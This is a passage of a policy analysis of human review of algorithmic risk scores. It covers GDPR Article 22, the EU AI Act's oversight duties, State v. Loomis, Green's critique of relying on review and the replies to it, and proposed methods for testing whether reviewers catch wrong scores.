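Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with several exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Read literally, the article does not apply if a person merely approves the machine's answer. Under guidance from Europe's data protection regulators, the reviewer must therefore have the authority and competence to change the decision. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) discuss this guidance in *Better together?*, a legal article unrelated to the paper of that name on the Colorado trial.

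The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, narrowed the gap further in December 2023. Schufa, a German credit agency, calculates people's credit scores and passes them to lenders, which decide whom to accept. The Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to give someone a contract. Involving a loan officer therefore doesn't by itself exempt the process from Article 22.

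Applying the ruling requires establishing how heavily a lender relies on the score. How often loan officers agree with the score is poor evidence of this, because they might have reached the same answer without it, as the judge in the Dane County trial usually did. Comparing decisions made with and without the score would be much more informative.

The EU's AI Act is more detailed. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's official text as amended in July 2026, requires providers (the organisations that develop high-risk AI systems) to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand a system's limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop the system. Providers must also enable reviewers to "remain aware" of automation bias. *Article 26* requires deployers, such as the banks and public agencies that use a system,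 to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These duties do not apply yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring and decisions about public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The July 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus set these dates, which were unchanged as of early October 2026. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* also lists the main stages as complete by 2 August 2028.

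American courts have relied more on the judge's discretion. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS at sentencing as long as the score did not determine the sentence. It also required written warnings, and the same warnings did not change laypeople's bail decisions in a later experiment. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because it found that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score.

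Green finds this reasoning circular, since a score that is never allowed to change a sentence has no use. The criticism is a little unfair, because a court can let scores influence sentences in general and still find that a particular sentence would have been the same without the score. But that is hard to know. In Green and Chen's 2020 experiment, the score changed how people made decisions without their seeming to notice, so a judge's own account of what she would have done is weak evidence.

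### The abilities that the duties depend on

| Duty | What the reviewer has to be able to do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detect anomalies (AI Act) | Tell wrong scores from right ones | Poor when reviewers had only the file, better when Allegheny County's screeners had the call and the county's records |
| Remain aware of automation bias (AI Act) | Act on that awareness | Professionals who knew that an AI might discriminate followed it as often as others followed a fair one |
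| Interpret the output (AI Act) | Know what the score reflects and what it leaves out | Explanations brought laypeople no clear gain in accuracy, but made loan evaluators' overrides more accurate |
| Override the output (AI Act, GDPR guidance) | Choose the right cases | About 90% of the judges in one city did worse than the algorithm, and the rest did better |
| Stop the system (AI Act) | Discover that the whole tool is faulty | Allegheny's screeners worked around many wrong scores but apparently never discovered the fault |
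| Limit the score's weight (*Loomis*) | Control its influence on one's own decisions | People's decisions changed in ways they did not seem to notice |

Agencies can easily let reviewers override a score, and many already do, but it is harder for reviewers to choose the right scores to override. They chose best when they had relevant information that the tool lacked, but Article 14 doesn't explicitly require anyone to provide it.

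The duty about automation bias is the weakest. Article 14 requires only that providers enable reviewers to remain aware of the bias, and people who know about a bias can still have it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the duty is hard to enforce and that the Act, by focusing on providers, does too little about how a system's design and setting cause the bias. For example, a provider might try to comply by adding a paragraph to the manual, while the bank that uses the system gives its staff two minutes per file.

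### Green's case against relying on review

Green first claims that most of the evidence shows people can't do what these policies require. He then argues that the policies do harm by making it easier for governments to adopt bad tools. If critics complain that a tool makes mistakes, the agency can reply that its staff are free to override it. This may be enough to get the tool approved, even if the overrides don't correct the mistakes. Allegheny County, for example, claimed that its tool had "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because workers were willing to use their discretion.

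He also argues that human review shifts blame from the leaders who chose a tool to the staff who use it. Detroit police arrested an innocent Black man after a facial recognition system gave them a wrong match. The companies behind the system and the police chief both blamed the officers. The chief said that "what failed was a horrible investigation", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have investigated more carefully, but they had not chosen such an unreliable system.

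Green supports these arguments with official statements and individual cases. He doesn't compare places that require human review with places that don't, so he can't show how often the requirement gets a bad tool approved. The evidence for his first claim also predates the child welfare trials in Colorado and Northampton County, in which caseworkers apparently did better with a score than without one.

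He overgeneralizes when he calls review an impossible task because agencies adopt algorithms that predict better than their staff and then ask the same staff to check them. This is a serious problem when a sound model is wrong about one person, but much less serious when its inputs are wrong, as they were in Allegheny County.

Green also argues that if a tool leaves out something essential to the decision, the agency should change the tool or stop using it. But the Colorado tool's designers deliberately left out the current report about the child, and the tool still seems to have helped the teams.

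### What Green would require instead

Green doesn't want algorithms to decide alone. He proposes that an agency justify its use of a tool in a written report, and that the public or an elected body approve the report before the agency can use the tool. A city could copy Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments need the city council's approval for surveillance technology.

The report would first have to show that using the tool is acceptable. Green would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, no matter how accurate the tool or how good the reviewer. For other uses, the agency would consider how much individual judgment the decision needs and how trustworthy the tool is.

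| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy tool | Mainly people, with the tool only if research shows a benefit | People alone |
| More trustworthy tool | Mainly the tool | Mainly people, with the tool only if research shows a benefit |

Sentencing and child protection clearly belong in the right-hand column. To use a trustworthy tool in either area, an agency would need evidence that the tool improves people's decisions and that people can oversee it as intended. Green suggests testing laypeople first, because they are cheap to recruit, and then professionals in a laboratory. After adopting the tool, the agency would keep monitoring how staff used it, including whether their overrides differed by race.

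The first step could exclude useful tools, because laypeople in an online test normally lack the extra information that seems to have helped Colorado's teams. A poor result from them should lead an agency to look more closely at its plans, but not to drop the tool on that evidence alone.

### Replies that depend on evidence

In *Human Oversight Done Right*, Walter (2023) replies that review sometimes works, using the study of Allegheny's call screeners as his main example. He concludes that the value of review depends on the context, the tool and the reviewer's expertise, and that lawmakers should improve it instead of giving it up. He is wrong to name Green as someone who would abandon it altogether. Like Walter, Green wants agencies to prove that review works before they rely on it.

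Walter also recommends giving reviewers feedback on their past decisions. In an online experiment he ran with Biermann and Horton, an explanation helped more people see that an algorithm was biased but did not improve their decisions on average. Feedback helped more people see the bias and also improved their decisions. That result conflicts with Green and Chen's 2019 experiment, where outcome feedback made people's percentage estimates worse, so an agency would need to test its own form of feedback.

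Another reply is that the AI Act requires competent, trained and supported reviewers, whereas most of the laboratory participants were online workers with a short tutorial. This is a fair objection to applying the laboratory results directly, but the evidence that qualified reviewers do well is mixed. Loan evaluators and child protection teams did well with their tools. Most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic study did worse than their tool, although they had experience and full authority to override it, so competence and authority are not enough to ensure good review, even if they are necessary.

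### Reasons for review other than accuracy

Corrêa and colleagues describe two reasons for human review that would hold even if reviewers never made decisions more accurate. The first is accountability. An AI system can't be legally liable for harm, so making a person responsible for the decision gives the victim someone to hold to account. The second is empathy. A teacher who talks to a failing student may learn that he is caring for his younger siblings and give him more time, whereas a fixed rule would penalise him.

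People may also value a hearing for its own sake. A woman who loses her benefits might reasonably want to explain herself to someone who can understand her and give reasons for the decision, even if a formula would be right slightly more often. Green himself cites research showing that people see algorithms' decisions as less fair and find being evaluated by an algorithm dehumanising. If hearings make people more willing to accept decisions as legitimate, a legislature might think them worth a few extra errors.

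Experiments on accuracy can't refute a judgment about values, but such judgments still rely on some facts. A hearing does little good if the official can't or won't change the decision. Accountability works only if the responsible person had real control, and Corrêa and colleagues worry that the AI Act puts too much of the burden on reviewers, whom they call the "last and weakest link in the oversight chain". Human reviewers are also there to provide sympathy, which a score can weaken if Skeem and colleagues' result is right. In their experiment, judges were more lenient toward a poor defendant than a richer one until they saw a risk assessment, and then the pattern reversed.

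Green's case also rests partly on values. He believes some tools would be unjust even if reviewers caught every error, and that better review would only make these tools harder to oppose. Someone who thinks it is acceptable to detain people for predicted crimes will disagree with him, and no experiment on reviewers could settle that disagreement.

A legislature needs to be clear about why it requires human review. If the purpose is to give people a hearing, the legislature should make sure that each hearing has enough time and a reviewer who can change the result. It can't use that purpose to assure the public that reviewers will catch the tool's mistakes.

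### Twelve mistaken assumptions

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, published a critique of human oversight in 2025. The paper, *TechDispatch*, lists 12 mistaken assumptions. Two concern the technology, including the belief that a system will hand unusual cases to a person. Seven concern how people and machines work together, including the beliefs that combining the two works better and that explanations improve oversight. The other three are that reviewers know what to do, are able to do it and have suitable intentions. The paper includes a disclaimer that it is neither a legal interpretation nor the Supervisor's policy.

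An employer can make human review meaningless. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which received different levels of help. Advisers could override the algorithm, but they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines, and some managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to people on welfare, many employees approved notices without properly reviewing them, partly because their targets rewarded volume.

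These cases are a useful corrective to experiments that focus on the reviewer's judgment, because even a skilled reviewer would probably have done little better under the same conditions. But the paper's cases were chosen to illustrate failures, and many come from aviation, self-driving cars and medicine, so they can't show how often human review of risk scores fails.

The paper's most practical proposal is that when staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were operating on its own. The paper also calls for standard ways of measuring how well reviewers detect and correct errors.

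### Testing the reviewer before using the tool

While the AI Act was still a proposal, Walter argued that it should require tests of oversight among the checks a high-risk system must pass before use. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine went further and called for randomised trials. Article 14, as adopted, requires oversight to be effective but does not require an experiment to show that it is. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive studies of reviewers at work. An inspector with a checklist could confirm that a bank trains its staff and that the software has an override button, but not that the staff override the right scores.

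A test that covered the main findings of the experiments would make five comparisons.

| Question | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Does the tool help the reviewers? | Their decisions with and without the score |
| Do the reviewers improve on the tool? | Their decisions with the score, and the tool's output for the same cases |
| Do they catch wrong scores? | How often they override wrong scores and correct ones |
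| Do they treat groups alike? | Override rates for people from different groups with the same score |
| Does the tool change how they weigh risk? | Decisions about people whom they think equally risky, with and without the score |

Lawmakers would have to decide in advance which results count as a pass. For example, the invented judge is right 66 times out of 100 alone and 71 times with a score that is right 74 times by itself. She would pass the first comparison in the table but fail Walter's basic test, which compares results under human review with those the algorithm would have produced alone.

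It is not obvious what should happen when human review fails. Walter would limit or prohibit human review that doesn't prevent harm, whereas The Parliament Magazine's author would not allow the system in its current form if people couldn't prevent its biases. The judge alone would make 66 correct decisions and the tool alone would make 74. But if only the tool were used, nobody would get a human hearing, and in Europe Article 22's restrictions on solely automated decisions would apply.

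Testers could check whether reviewers catch wrong scores by planting false entries in the data behind some scores and leaving the true facts in the case file. They would also need to count overrides of correct scores, because a reviewer who overrides every score will catch every error. If 50 of 1,000 scores are wrong, and reviewers override 60% of the wrong scores and 10% of the correct ones, they will override 30 wrong scores and 95 correct ones.

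| | Scores | Overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 50 | 30 |
| Correct | 950 | 95 |

If overriding a wrong score always fixes a mistake and overriding a correct one always creates a mistake, the reviewers fix 30 mistakes and create 95. Review is then worthwhile only if leaving a wrong score in place does more than about three times as much harm as overriding a correct one (95 / 30 ≈ 3.2). If the reviewers overrode only 2% of the correct scores, they would create 19 mistakes, and review would be worthwhile even if both kinds of mistake were equally harmful.

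The example also shows why a high rate of agreement doesn't prove that review is a formality. Perfect reviewers would override only the 50 wrong scores and agree with the other 95%. An audit described in the *TechDispatch* found that Spanish police followed VioGén, a tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. That rate would be consistent with either ideal review or officers hardly reading the file. According to Green, some official guidance treats decisions as automated if staff agree with the algorithm too often, which could push reviewers to override correct scores.

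The test should match reviewers' normal working conditions, including their caseload, time limits and pressure from managers. Planted errors should be rare, because people become less vigilant when they seldom find one. If one in five scores were wrong, reviewers would probably look better than they are. The testers could use closed or invented cases so that the planted errors don't harm real defendants or children.

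Airports already test the staff who watch X-ray screens for weapons. Software adds images of fictional threats at unpredictable times, and the screener learns immediately whether she caught them. A court could insert an occasional test file in the same way and withdraw it before anyone acted on it. But unlike an airport, a court would know the right answer only for errors that it planted, such as a missing conviction. Test files would therefore not show how well a judge handles a correctly calculated score that happens to be wrong about someone.

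A test with old cases also has the problem of selective labels, and a provider can't run a test in every court that might buy its tool. Corrêa and colleagues argue that deployers should identify and test the reviewer's tasks themselves, since they know how they will use the system and on whom. A small county may handle too few cases to do this well, so several counties with similar procedures might have to run a test together.
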